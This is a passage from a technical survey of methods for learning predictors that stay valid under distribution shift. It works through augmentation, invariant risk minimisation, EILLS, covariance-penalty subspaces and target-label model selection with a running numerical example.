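Calculations with the running example show that Theorem 10 needs two qualifications that Yang and colleagues do not give.

The extra term is zero, for example, when each copy is (u, −v). Every original contributes vz to the equation for the weight on v, and its copy contributes −vz, so the total is zero in any sample. The products of u and v cancel in the same way. Augmented-data ERM therefore gives v no weight and fits u exactly as the constrained model does. Yang and colleagues still state in their 2023 version that EER_e is positive. However, the lower bound in the proof of Example 3 includes a factor that depends on the average of the original and altered features, and this factor is zero when the copies exactly reverse an environmental direction.

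Augmented-data ERM can also have the lower risk. With copies (u, 2v) and a source at k = 1, its weight on u has an error of approximately the sample average of u(z − 0.45v). The variance of z − 0.45v is

1 − 0.9 + 0.405 = 0.505,

so the weight on u has a variance of about 0.505/N. For the constrained model, the noise is z itself, and the variance is about 1/N. Although v is a bad feature to use in the target, in the source it explains part of z and so makes the estimate of the other weight more precise.

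If v is uncorrelated with z in the target and has variance r there, augmented-data ERM has an excess risk of about 0.505/N + 0.09r, compared with 1/N under the constraint. Its excess risk is therefore lower when r is below about 5.5/N. With 100 samples and r = 0.01, for example, the excess risk is about 0.006 for augmented-data ERM and 0.010 under the constraint. This case satisfies all the assumptions of Theorem 10, so the theorem's inequality cannot be true in general.

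The faulty step is the bound on the invariant part of the error. It would be valid if z were independent of all the source features, as in Example 3. Augmented-data ERM would then be a linear unbiased estimator of b\*, and by the Gauss–Markov theorem no such estimator has lower variance than least squares on the invariant features. But the condition fails when v is correlated with z in the source, which is the case where the learner needs protection.

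The second exception matters little in practice. It requires a target in which v is almost constant, and the threshold of 5.5/N shrinks as the source sample grows. The first is more useful because it shows that a well-chosen alteration can make ERM on augmented data as good as the constraint.

### Choosing the penalty when the relation shifts

Yang and colleagues call an alteration label-invariant if the label has the same distribution given the altered features as given the original ones. In the source of the running example, changing (u, v) to (u, 2v) is not label-invariant. At k = 1, the expected label is u + v/2 given the original features, but u + v for a source sample with features (u, 2v). The alteration preserves the invariant predictor but not the source's regression function.

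The advice that follows from Theorem 2 is therefore dangerous under a conditional shift. When the augmented copies double v, a penalty of strength μ gives v a weight of 0.5/(1 + μ).

| μ | Weight on v | Risk in the source, k = 1 | Risk in a target with k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.63 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| no limit | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Choosing μ by validation on enough source data would give μ = 0, the worst value for this target. The penalty improves the model on the target only by making it worse on the source. Whoever sets μ must therefore decide in advance that the source relation is untrustworthy, or use information from outside the source.

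### Alterations as interventions

The cases in which augmented-data ERM reduces bias can be explained causally. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, study features and labels that share a hidden cause, as v and y share z. They point out that altered copies have the same distribution as data from an experiment in which someone intervened on the features. For example, adding random noise to v weakens its relation to z, whether an experimenter adds the noise during the experiment or a program adds it afterwards.

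Their benchmark is the causal function, which is u in the running example. They prove that, for a linear model with normal variables and an infinite sample, adding noise in directions the causal function ignores never moves augmented-data ERM further from that function. The noise brings the model closer if and only if it overlaps with the directions in which the features are correlated with the hidden cause. When noise of variance g is added to v, training on the copies gives v a weight of 1/(2 + g), which is 0.33 for g = 1 and 0.1 for g = 8.

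This result suggests using harmless alterations freely, as Akbar and colleagues recommend, but it depends on the alteration being mean-zero noise. Halving v is equally harmless to the causal function, yet it raised the weight from 0.5 to 0.6. Being closer to the causal function also does not guarantee a lower target risk, as a target with k = 1 shows.

They then propose a method based on instrumental variables. An instrument is a quantity that changes the features but is unrelated to the hidden causes of the label, such as a random assignment in an experiment. The random amount by which a program alters each sample has this property. The first term of their objective measures how well the model's average prediction for each alteration matches the label, which discourages predictions that change with the alteration. The second term is the ordinary loss on the altered copies, multiplied by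 a constant a. They prove that the resulting model is at least as close to the causal function as the one from augmented-data ERM, and that it has the lowest worst-case risk over alterations stronger than those in the data.

In the running example, this method gives v a weight of

1/(2 + g(1 + 1/a)).

With g = 1 and a = 0.1, this weight is about 0.08, compared with 0.33 for augmented-data ERM. A consistency penalty with μ = 1 + 1/a gives the same weight. For additive noise and a linear model, the instrumental method and consistency regularisation are therefore the same remedy, and both penalise the model's sensitivity to deliberate changes.

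### Copies in neural networks

Training dynamics matter little in linear models, since least squares has one solution. In a neural network, augmented copies can also affect which features the network learns first. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) describes a network that learns to detect grass instead of cows and then memorises the few pictures of cows in deserts. Blurring the pictures removes much of the grass texture but leaves the shape of the cow, so the network learns the shape more easily.

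They prove a version of this for a simplified two-layer network. Without augmented copies, the network learns the common useful features and memorises the remaining samples by their noise, but it learns all the useful features when the copies make them equally common. In one of their experiments, randomly moving a spurious feature by up to two pixels in each pass through the data significantly improved test performance, although no other pixel changed. The shift only makes the feature harder to learn, since the feature and its relation to the label remain.

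So augmented-data ERM may work better in networks than the weight of 0.3 suggests, but it does not guarantee invariance there either. Shen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on many shifted and rescaled images were still sensitive to single-pixel shifts on inputs far from the training data.

### Knowing what to alter

All of these methods require knowing in advance which directions to perturb. In their simulations, Akbar and colleagues construct the alterations from the true function, which they say is "of course unavailable in practice". For photographs, common sense can supply much of the required knowledge. In tables of medical or economic records, it is often unclear which columns have an unstable relation to the label, and someone who knew could delete those columns instead of perturbing them.

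Augmentation gives only partial protection when we know only some of the unstable features. Suppose the running example has two environmental features, v₁ = kz + w₁ and v₂ = kz + w₂, with independent noise. In a source with k = 1, plain ERM gives each a weight of 1/3. If the augmented copies alter only v₁, the consistency constraint removes it, but the weight on v₂ rises to 1/2 because v₂ is now the only feature that predicts z. In a target with k = −1, the excess risk over u falls by only a quarter, from 2 to 1.5.

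Altering too much also increases risk. If the copies change u as well as v, in independent directions, the constraint forces the weights on both to zero, so the model always predicts 0. Its risk is 2 in every domain, twice that of the invariant predictor. A finite penalty reduces this error but also allows some weight on v.

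## Enforcing invariance with several labelled source domains

Augmentation only works if someone knows what to alter. Several labelled sources can reveal this, because the unstable features already differ between them. In the cow and camel datasets, the difference between 60% and 90% shows that the background is unstable, even if nobody suspected it. This approach requires labels from every source and a record of which source each example came from.

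Suppose the sources in the running example have k = 1 and k = 0.5. The best weight on u is 1 in both, but the best weight on v is 0.5 in one and 0.4 in the other. Pooled training averages over this difference. Minimising the highest source risk doesn't help much, because Arjovsky and colleagues show that it amounts to minimising some weighted average of the source risks. For these two sources, every weighted average gives v a weight between 0.4 and 0.5. The learner needs an invariance penalty to ignore v. This is a term in the training objective that is large when the fitted relation differs between sources.

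### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the model into a representation Φ and a predictor w that takes Φ(x) as input. It chooses both to minimise the sum of the source risks, subject to the constraint that no other predictor of the label from Φ(x) has a lower risk than w in any source. For squared loss, this means that the expected label given Φ(x) is the same in every source. The problem has two levels because checking the constraint requires a separate minimisation for each source, which takes too much computation to repeat at every step of training a network.

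Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty that measures how far w is from satisfying each source's least-squares equations. A more obvious penalty, the squared distance between w and each source's own best predictor, can drive gradient descent away from the representation it should find. For example, let Φ(x) be (u, cv) and w be (1, 0), so that the model predicts u whatever c is. In the source with k = 1, the best weight on cv is 0.5/c, and the squared distance is 0.25/c². This grows without limit as c approaches zero and then drops to zero at c = 0, so gradient descent would move away from c = 0. The least-squares penalty is c²k² in this example, which falls smoothly to zero as c approaches zero.

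One loophole remains. Shrinking Φ and enlarging w by the same factor reduces this penalty without changing any prediction. They close it by fixing w at the number 1, so that Φ becomes the whole model. The practical objective is then

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (dRₑ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)² ],

where Rₑ is the risk in source e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative shows whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a constant would lower the risk in that source. For squared loss, it is zero when the average product of prediction and residual is zero.

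This is only one condition per source, and an unstable model can satisfy it. For a model au + bv and sources with k = 1 and k = 0.5, the conditions are

a(a − 1) + 2b² − b = 0 and a(a − 1) + 1.25b² − 0.5b = 0.

Subtracting one from the other gives b = 0 or b = 2/3, so the only models with zero penalty are 0, u, (u + 2v)/3 and 2(u + v)/3. The last has the lowest total source risk, 1.67 compared with 2 for u, so IRM with a large λ selects it. This is the unstable model from the discussion of what the sources can identify. At k = −1, the kind of target the penalty was meant for, this model does even worse than the pooled model.

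Sources with k = 1 and k = 0 do not cause this problem. Subtracting the equations gives b = 0 or b = 1, but no real a satisfies them when b = 1. This leaves b = 0, so IRM finds u.

### How many sources IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models with d features, invariance across about d − r + d/r sufficiently different sources implies invariance everywhere. Here r is the rank of the representation, the number of independent directions it keeps. With ten features, this means 19 sources at rank 1 and 7 at rank 5. The running example requires three. They regard the theorem as pessimistic. In their simulations with 20 features and only three sources, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM in every set-up, often by orders of magnitude.

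Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, are less optimistic. They study classification with unlimited data from each source, so there is no sampling error. The label y is 1 or −1, and each feature is normally distributed given the label. The means and variances of the invariant features given the label are the same in every domain, while those of the environmental features vary. The learner receives a mixture of the two groups of features.

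"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that if the mixture is linear and there are no more sources than environmental features, IRM generally selects a model that uses environmental features. The proof uses a weighted sum of these features whose mean, given y = 1, is the same multiple of its variance in every source. This multiple determines the best weight on a normally distributed feature, so the sum satisfies IRM's invariance condition. Each source adds one equation and each environmental feature adds one unknown, so such a sum exists unless the means are linearly dependent. Adding it to the invariant features lowers the risk in every source. If the sum is informative enough, a model that uses only the sum makes fewer errors on the sources than the invariant predictor.

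Rosenfeld and colleagues also state that IRM succeeds, under mild conditions, once there are more sources than environmental features, but this is not always true, even in their own model. In a counterexample with two sources, the one invariant feature has mean y and variance 1. The single environmental feature has mean y and variance 1 in one source, and mean 4y and variance 6 in the other. Twice the invariant feature plus the environmental one then has mean 3y and variance 5 in the first source, and mean 6y and variance 10 in the second. The ratio of the mean's coefficient to the variance is 0.6 in both, so this sum passes the test, and it separates the classes better than the invariant feature does in either source. The example does not depend on these exact values, because small changes to the means and variances only slightly change the factor of 2 by which the invariant feature must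 be multiplied.

### Targets unlike the sources

Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear model that looks invariant in the sources but isn't in the target. For each class in each source, they draw a ball around the mean of the environmental features, large enough to hold nearly all the samples. The model uses only the invariant features inside these balls, but outside them it uses every feature, as ERM would.

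The share of source samples outside the balls shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental features. With 100 such features and one choice of radius, the bound on this share is about four in a million. The IRM penalty is then almost zero, and the model's source risk can be slightly lower than the invariant predictor's. But if the target's means lie far enough from those of all the sources, nearly every target sample falls outside the balls, and the model behaves like ERM. If the relation between the environmental features and the label is also strongly reversed, the model misclassifies more than 97% of target samples.

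The theorem shows that such a model exists but does not show that training will find it. A network might extend the invariant rule beyond the balls, but the objective does not favour that outcome.

Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several variants of IRM, including one that penalises differences in risk between sources. In the running example, this variant rejects 2(u + v)/3 for sources with k = 1 and k = 0.5, because the model's risk differs between them. The variant fails for sources with k = 1 and k = 2, where u + 2v/3 has the same risk of 0.56 in both, lower than that of u, but a risk of 3.22 at k = −1.

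### Recovering the invariant subspace directly

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) responded with *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, which uses the same model but extracts more information from the sources. For each source, their method averages the observed features over all examples with a given label. The invariant features contribute equally to each source's average, so the averages differ only in environmental directions. With one more source than there are environmental features, the differences generally span all of these directions. The method removes these directions and trains a classifier on what is left.

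This is the same number of sources as in the claim by Rosenfeld and colleagues, but here it is enough. In the counterexample above, the class averages for y = 1 are (1, 1) and (1, 4). They differ only in the environmental feature, so the method correctly removes that feature. A second version compares the covariance matrices within a class. It needs only two sources if the variances of the environmental features differ between them, however many such features there are.

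In return, the method makes the stronger assumption that the invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every source, so they must also be conditionally invariant components in the sense of Wu and colleagues. The running example meets this requirement for the means, since the mean of (u, v) given y is (y/2, ky/2) and only the second entry depends on k. Applied to regression, the same calculation would even separate u from v when k is 2 and 0.5, where the two regressions are identical.

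But suppose u has variance 1 in a source with k = 1 and variance 3 in one with k = 0.5. The means of (u, v) given y are then (0.5y, 0.5y) and (0.75y, 0.125y). They agree only along 3u + 2v, so the method would keep that mixture rather than u alone, even though u still predicts y the same way in both sources.

### Environment invariant linear least squares

Fan and colleagues avoid the weakness of IRM's single condition by testing each feature separately. Their method, environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), minimises

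Σₑ Eₑ[(y − b′x)²] + γ Σⱼ 1{bⱼ ≠ 0} Σₑ (Eₑ[(y − b′x)xⱼ])².

The first part is the total source risk, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The indicator 1{bⱼ ≠ 0} equals 1 if the model uses feature xⱼ and 0 otherwise. The penalty is therefore zero when the residual is uncorrelated with every feature the model uses, in every source. This is equivalent to the model being the best linear one for its chosen features in each source.

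The model 2(u + v)/3 fails this test. Whether k = 1 or k = 0.5, its residual has covariance 1/3 with u and −1/3 with v. The two covariances cancel in IRM's condition, but EILLS squares them separately.

The indicator exempts features that the model leaves out. Without it, the penalty would also apply to the invariant predictor, because the residual of u is z, which is correlated with v whenever k is not zero. A penalty on all features would therefore push the model towards using v. The risk term is also needed, because a model that uses no features has zero penalty.

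### How large the penalty must be

The running example shows how strongly γ depends on the difference between the sources. Consider a model u + bv with unlimited data from sources with k = 1 and k = 0. (The best weight on u is 1 for any γ.) Compared with the model u, adding bv changes the total risk by 3b² − 2b. The residual's covariance with v is 1 − 2b in one source and −b in the other, so the penalty is γ(5b² − 4b + 1). The whole objective changes by

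(3 + 5γ)b² − (2 + 4γ)b + γ.

Its minimum over b is γ − (1 + 2γ)²/(3 + 5γ). EILLS drops v when this is positive, which means

γ² − γ − 1 > 0, or γ > 1.62.

With k = 1 and k = 0.5, the same steps give a change in risk of 3.25b² − 3b and a penalty of γ(5.5625b² − 5.25b + 1.25). The condition becomes

γ² − 61γ − 36 > 0, or γ > 61.6.

The coefficient of γ², before dividing through, is (k₁ − k₂)²(1 − k₁k₂)². It is zero when the two sources have the same best weight on v, and the required γ grows rapidly as the coefficient approaches zero. The last column of the next table gives the number of samples per source needed for the difference between the two fitted weights on v to be about three standard errors.

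| Values of k in the sources | Best weights on v | γ needed to drop v | Samples per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0.5 and −0.5 | any positive value | fewer than 10 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 1.62 | about 45 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 61.6 | about 800 |
| 1 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.497 | about 69,000 | about 650,000 |
| 2 and 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.4 | no value is enough | no number is enough |

Two sources are therefore enough in principle, but if they are nearly alike, the learner needs a very large penalty and a lot of data. Fan and colleagues make the same point with an example about cows and camels. If 90% of the animals stand on their usual background in one source and 60% in the other, a moderate γ is enough, but if the figures are 90% and 89%, γ must be much larger. In their general theorem, a sufficient γ is proportional to the squared average bias divided by the variance of the bias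 between sources.

A penalty that is slightly too weak to make EILLS drop v can give a higher target risk than no penalty. With source domains at k = 1 and k = 0, the weight on v below the threshold is (1 + 2γ)/(3 + 5γ), which rises from 0.33 at γ = 0 to 0.38 just before the threshold. Over the same range, the risk in a target with k = −1 rises from 1.89 to 2.06, then falls to 1 once EILLS drops v.

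### Error rate and comparison with pooled training

With n samples from each of E sources, p features and a γ of moderate size, Fan and colleagues bound the error in the EILLS coefficients by a multiple of

√(p/(nE)) + p/n.

With few sources, the square-root term dominates the bound. This term is the usual rate for least squares on all nE samples, so EILLS can use the whole sample nearly as efficiently as pooled training, but without the bias. However, the bound is also proportional to γ, so it becomes weak when the sources barely differ.

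They tested this in a simulation with two sources and 12 features. Three features were causes of the label, and three were effects that bias pooled training. The squared error of pooled least squares stayed at about 4 however many samples they added. With γ = 20, EILLS's error was about 0.1 at 200 samples per source and kept falling with more samples. In one trial with 300 samples per source, every γ between 15 and 3,000 removed the three biasing features and kept the causes. When γ exceeded about 4,000, the risk term had too little influence, and the method began to drop true causes.

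In the same simulation, IRM stayed close to the pooled solution, although Fan and colleagues used the true coefficients to choose the best possible λ for it. Arjovsky and colleagues, by contrast, found large gains from IRM in their own simulations. Each team tested its method on data it had designed, so neither result shows how IRM performs in general. Invariant causal prediction still missed causes at 1,000 samples per source.

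### Why the search is hard

The indicator makes EILLS difficult to compute because the method has to compare subsets of features. There are about a million subsets for 20 features and a billion for 30. A continuous approximation allows gradient descent to handle larger problems, but it may not find the best subset.

Gu and colleagues (2025) show that this difficulty is inherent in the problem. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some set of features has the same nonzero least-squares coefficients in two sources, even when the learner knows all covariances exactly. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case.

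The proof turns a known hard problem, 3SAT, into a question about invariant sets. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is true. Seven of the eight ways to set the three variables in a clause make it true. Gu and colleagues create one feature for each of these seven settings in each clause, plus one extra, so m clauses give 7m + 1 features.

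In one source, the features are uncorrelated and each has a covariance of 1 with the label, so any set of features has coefficients of 1. In the other source, any two features whose settings conflict also have a covariance with each other. The covariances with the label are then chosen so that a set's coefficients are again 1 only if it contains the extra feature and exactly one setting for each clause, with no conflicts. Such a set is a solution to the 3SAT problem, so a fast method for finding invariant sets would also solve 3SAT.

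The number of invariant sets equals the number of 3SAT solutions. Since 3SAT remains hard when there is at most one solution, finding invariant sets remains hard when the invariant set is unique. More data would not make the problem easier, because the proof already assumes exact covariances. It is also hard to compute an approximate answer within a certain distance of an invariant solution. These are worst-case results, and many practical problems may have structure that makes the search easier.

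### A penalty that moves gradually

Gu and colleagues propose a method that exploits such structure. They rescale every feature to have a pooled variance of 1 and then minimise

½ (average source risk) + γ Σⱼ wⱼ |bⱼ|.

The weight wⱼ measures how much the best prediction from xⱼ varies between sources. In the simplest version, the learner regresses y on xⱼ alone in each source and in the pooled data, and wⱼ is the root-mean-square difference between the source predictions and the pooled ones. A feature that predicts y the same way in every source has a weight of zero and incurs no penalty. The learner calculates the weights in advance, so the remaining problem is convex.

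With k = 1 and k = 0.5 in the running example, u has a weight of zero and v has a weight of 0.062. The coefficient of v, in its original units, is

0.46 (1 − γ/9.5)

until it reaches zero at γ = 9.5. It declines steadily, whereas under EILLS it jumps to zero.

| γ | Coefficient of v | Risk at k = 1 | Risk at k = 0.5 | Risk at k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled training) | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.35 |
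| 4.7 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.57 |
| 9.5 or more (invariant predictor) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An intermediate γ gives some protection against a reversal and keeps part of the benefit of v if the target resembles the sources. Gu and colleagues prove that each value of γ gives the best worst-case performance, relative to always predicting zero, over a family of distributions. These have the pooled feature covariances, but the covariance of each xⱼ with the label may differ from its pooled value by up to γwⱼ. The family therefore allows large changes only for features whose predictions already varied between sources.

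Weak differences between sources remain a problem. With k = 1 and k = 0, the coefficient of v reaches zero at γ = 1.4 instead of 9.5. As with the consistency penalty, choosing γ by validation on source data would give γ = 0, so the choice needs information from outside the sources. In their applications, Gu and colleagues choose γ to minimise error on a separate validation domain.

The simplest version can also penalise features that it should keep. If y is x₁ + x₂ plus noise and the correlation between x₁ and x₂ changes across sources, the pair predicts y stably but neither feature does so alone. Gu and colleagues therefore allow wⱼ to be the smallest variation found in any set of at most m features that contains xⱼ. With m = 2, both features in this example have a penalty weight of zero. For a large enough γ, the method finds the invariant predictor if the sources differ enough to identify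 it and each of its features belongs to some invariant set of at most m features. With 100 features and m = 2, the learner checks only 5,050 sets, but the number grows quickly with m.

### Learning a subspace instead of a subset

A search over subsets fails if every measured variable mixes stable and unstable quantities. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues look for a linear subspace instead, and they use one labelled source and unlabelled target data in place of several labelled sources. They choose a matrix V, whose columns are orthogonal directions of length 1, and weights α on those directions to minimise

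Eₛ[(y − α′V′x)²] + υ‖α‖² + (η/2) ‖V′(Cₜ − Cₛ)V‖².

The last term is the sum of squared changes in the feature covariances within the subspace, which can be computed without target labels. In the causal model, only the distribution of the hidden factor shifts. A change in the factor's variance changes the feature covariances, so directions with stable covariances are also safe for prediction.

The objective is not convex, so gradient descent may stop at a suboptimal solution. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues prove that nearly all such stopping points are still good if η is large and the target features vary more than the source features. At these points, the cosine of the smallest angle between the learned subspace and the directions affected by the hidden factor is at most of order (υη²)^(−1/6). Halving this bound requires increasing η eightfold. They also show that the gap between target and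 source risk approaches the gap for an ideal model that avoids the affected directions. But the source risk itself tends to rise with η, so the target risk may be lowest at an intermediate value.

The running example violates the causal model, because k changes how z affects v. If k goes from 1 to −1, the covariances stay the same and the penalty is zero for every subspace, so the method cannot detect the reversal. If k goes from 1 to 2, the variance of v rises from 2 to 5, and a strong penalty leads the method to discard v, even though the source model has a risk of 0.25 in that target, compared with 1 for a model that uses only u. A change in the features helps to identify harmful shifts only if it accompanies a harmful change in their relation to the label.

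### When pooled training is nearly invariant

An invariance penalty may be unnecessary when the sources differ greatly. Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that this explains why ERM sometimes does as well as methods designed for invariance. In their example, the label is a multiple of a cause plus noise of variance b, and a second feature is the label plus noise of variance c. ERM gives the second feature a weight of b/(b + c), which is close to zero when c is much larger than b.

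However, this happens because the second feature is noisy, not because the domains differ. One of their simulated datasets has 30 domains, with b = 1 and c running from 1 to 30. Pooled training gives the second feature a weight of about 0.06, but it would give the same weight if c were 15.5 in every domain. With two domains, where c is 0.01 in one and 0.1 in the other, the weight is about 0.95 even though the domains differ.

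Zheng and Teng's general theorem, which they say applies to any learning method, cannot hold as stated. It gives an upper bound on the share of domains in which an estimator makes more than a small error, and the bound falls as the assumed limit on the difference between domains rises. With 1,000 domains, the bound can be as low as 4% at 95% confidence, but a method that ignores the data and always gives the wrong label fails in every domain.

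A weaker form of their claim holds in the running example, where variety among the sources lowers the pooled weight on v. If two equally large sources have k = 1 + t and k = 1 − t, this weight is 1/(2 + t²). It falls to 0.09 when k is 4 and −2, but sources may rarely differ this much. When k is 2 and 0, the weight is still 0.33, whereas EILLS removes v completely for any γ above 4.24.

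## Deciding between the invariant and the full model with a few target labels

Removing v protects against the worst target, but the actual target may be mild. In the running example, a source model fitted at k = 1 has lower risk than the invariant predictor for every target k between about 0.27 and 3.73. We cannot determine from source data alone whether the target lies in that range, but we can with a few labelled target examples, and Kostin and colleagues work out how many are needed.

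### The skin cancer example

They work with the skin cancer problem mentioned earlier, which involves two patient populations. The features are two causes of the disease, x₁ and x₂, and two symptoms, x₃ and x₄. In the source,

y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, x₃ = y + noise and x₄ = y + noise,

where the causes and all the noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the target, the means of x₁ and x₂ are higher by t, and x₃ is y + t + noise. The other symptom, x₄, presents in the same way in both populations.

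The full source model averages three equally good measurements of y, namely x₁ + x₂, x₃ and x₄, so its source risk is 1/3. In the target, the offset in x₃ moves this average by t/3, which adds t²/9 to the risk.

| Features used | Target risk | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 + t² | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| x₁ and x₂ (the causes) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂ and x₄ (the largest invariant set) | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
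| all four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The full model has a lower risk than the largest invariant set until t reaches √(3/2), or about 1.22. It has a lower risk than the causes alone until t reaches about 2.45 standard deviations of the noise. Using only the causes is therefore worse than ignoring the shift, unless the shift is large.

Some sets that are neither invariant nor complete do even better. A source model that uses x₁, x₃ and x₄ has a target risk of 0.4 + 0.04t², which is lower than the risks of the full model and the largest invariant set when t is between 0.97 and 1.58. Without x₂, the prediction is too low in the target, but the offset in x₃ raises it, so the two errors partly cancel. If x₃ had shifted down, the errors would have added.

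Because such coincidences depend on the target, causal knowledge cannot always reduce the number of feature sets worth considering. Kostin and colleagues prove that each of the 2^d subsets of d features can be the best for some target, even if the learner knows the whole causal graph and which mechanisms may shift. In their example, the label is the only cause of every feature, and a given set gives the best model when large shifts affect exactly the features outside it.

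### What a comparison of the sources misses

Suppose the learner has two labelled sources that differ only in the mean of x₁. Every set that contains x₁ then passes the invariance test, as in the earlier version with three features. There are eight such sets here. Invariant causal prediction returns their intersection, {x₁}, which has the highest risk in the table.

Methods that use an invariance penalty make the opposite mistake. The regression on all four features is the same in both sources, with a risk of 1/3 in each, so its penalty is zero under both IRM and the variant that compares risks between sources. It also has the lowest source risk of any model, so both methods return it. Minimising the highest source risk gives the same model, so none of these methods finds {x₁, x₂, x₄}.

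The right set is nevertheless among the eight that pass the test, so Kostin and colleagues keep all eight and use target labels to choose between them.

### A procedure for choosing

The obvious way to use the target labels is to pick the candidate with the lowest average loss on them. If all the candidates are bad, this leads to negative transfer, meaning a higher target risk than training on the target labels alone would give. With M candidates and n target labels, the chosen candidate's risk can also exceed the best candidate's by an amount of order √(log M/n), which shrinks slowly as n grows.

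The procedure that Kostin and colleagues propose deals with both problems:

1. Fit one model to the source data for each candidate set, always including the full set, and split the target labels into two halves.
2. Fit a target-only model by least squares to the first half. Discard every candidate whose predictions on target inputs differ from this model's, in mean square, by more than a multiple of p/n, where p is the number of features. If no candidate remains, return the target-only model.
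3. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average, called the aggregate, that favours those with low loss.
4. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ from the aggregate's, in mean square, by more than a multiple of log M/n, where M is now the number of remaining candidates.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a round discards nothing, and return the aggregate. If a round discards everything, return the candidate closest to the aggregate.

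Step 2 works because the target-only model's excess risk over the best linear model for the target is of order p/n. A candidate much further away than that must be worse than the target-only model.

Averaging in step 3 avoids the slow rate. If two models have equal risk under squared loss and their predictions differ by D in root mean square, their average has a risk that is lower by D²/4. The sampling error in comparing their losses is about D/√n if the label noise has a variance near 1. An unlucky comparison may raise the risk by about D/√n, but averaging lowers it by D²/4, and D/√n − D²/4 is never more than 1/n. A method that must pick a single model does not get this reduction. With M = 16 candidates and n = 100 labels, the fast rate (log M)/n is 0.03, whereas the slow rate √((log M)/n) is 0.17.

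### What the procedure guarantees

The risk margin of a candidate is the gap between its target risk and that of the best candidate. Kostin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the procedure's excess risk over the best linear model for the target is at most the smaller of

C p/n and ε + Δ_max + 3r.

Here C is a constant, ε is the best candidate's excess risk, and r is an error from the finite source sample that vanishes as the sample grows. Δ_max is the largest margin that the procedure may fail to detect, meaning the largest that is at most a constant times ε + log M/n + r. The theorem assumes bounded features and labels, no redundant features, and at least on the order of p log p target labels.

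The term C p/n rules out negative transfer only up to a constant factor. The target-only model in step 2 uses half of the labels, so its error is roughly twice what it would be with all of them.

The other term can be much smaller. With 20 features and noise of variance 1, training on target labels alone takes about 2,000 labels to reach an excess risk of 0.01. If one candidate on the list has an excess risk that low and every other candidate is clearly worse, the number of labels the procedure needs depends on the number of features but not on how low that excess risk is.

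### Why about 1/margin labels are necessary

No method can do much better when two candidates are close. The proof uses two features, exactly one of which equals 1 in each example. In the source, the expected label is √Δ whichever feature equals 1. One candidate uses only the first feature, so it predicts √Δ when that feature is 1 and zero otherwise. The other candidate does the same with the second feature.

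In the target, the expected label is still √Δ for one of the features but zero for the other. One candidate is exactly right, and the other has an excess risk of Δ. The learner has to distinguish a mean of √Δ from a mean of zero, which takes about 1/Δ labels because the label variance is about 1. With fewer than about 0.1/Δ labels, every method has at least a 3/8 chance of an excess risk of Δ/8 or more in one of the two possible targets. This holds even with unlimited source data, and it includes methods that average the candidates.

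About 1/Δ labels are also enough for two candidates, but only if the better one is close to the best model for the target. The skin cancer example shows why this condition matters. Suppose the learner compares the average squared errors of the full model and the model that uses x₁, x₂ and x₄. The next table gives the approximate number of target labels the learner needs to choose the better model 95% of the time.

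| t | Full model's risk | Margin | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | about 20 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.06 | about 320 |
| 1.2 | 0.49 | 0.007 | about 26,000 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.28 | about 30 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.83 | about 6 |

Near the crossover, the number of target labels needed grows as 1/Δ² rather than 1/Δ. Both candidates there have an excess risk of about 1/6 over the best target model, which has a risk of 1/3 if it includes a constant term. Under the theorem, the procedure may therefore return either. This does little harm, because the wrong choice at t = 1.2 raises the risk by only 0.007.

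### Small and large shifts

Knowing the invariant set does not help when the shift is small. The full model's excess risk, t²/9, is then close to zero, and the procedure needs only a few labels to keep the full model. A learner who commits to the invariant set in advance has a risk of 1/2, although 1/3 was achievable.

When the shift is large, the margin grows in proportion to t², so the number of labels needed to reject the full model falls as 1/t². Kostin and colleagues prove a general version for linear causal models without hidden confounding, in which shifts of size t are added to the features. They show that the risk of every invariant feature set stays the same, while the risk of every other set grows as t², except in rare coincidences. The learner can then use target labels to eliminate the unstable sets, even if it starts from all subsets without information about the causes.

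The guarantee in that case is only as good as the worst invariant set on the list. In the example, that set is the pair of causes, which has a risk of 1. The margin between it and the largest invariant set is 1/2 however large t is, so a larger shift doesn't make it easier to choose between the two. Causal knowledge helps by keeping weak invariant sets off the list.

In simulations of the example with four or eight target labels, the procedure followed the full model when t was small. When t was large, its risk approached 1/2, even when the list contained all 16 subsets. At intermediate values of t, its risk with four labels rose above 1/2, and rose further for longer lists. Using eight labels removed much of this excess.

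### When target labels are enough on their own

Even the better of the source candidates may do worse on the target than a model trained only on target labels. In the running example with a target at k = −1, the invariant predictor u has an excess risk of 0.5 over the best target model. Least squares on n target labels has an expected excess risk of 1/(n − 3), which is lower once n exceeds 5. The invariant predictor is more useful when there are many features. With 98 additional irrelevant features, least squares on the target alone would need more than 201 labels to do better than u.

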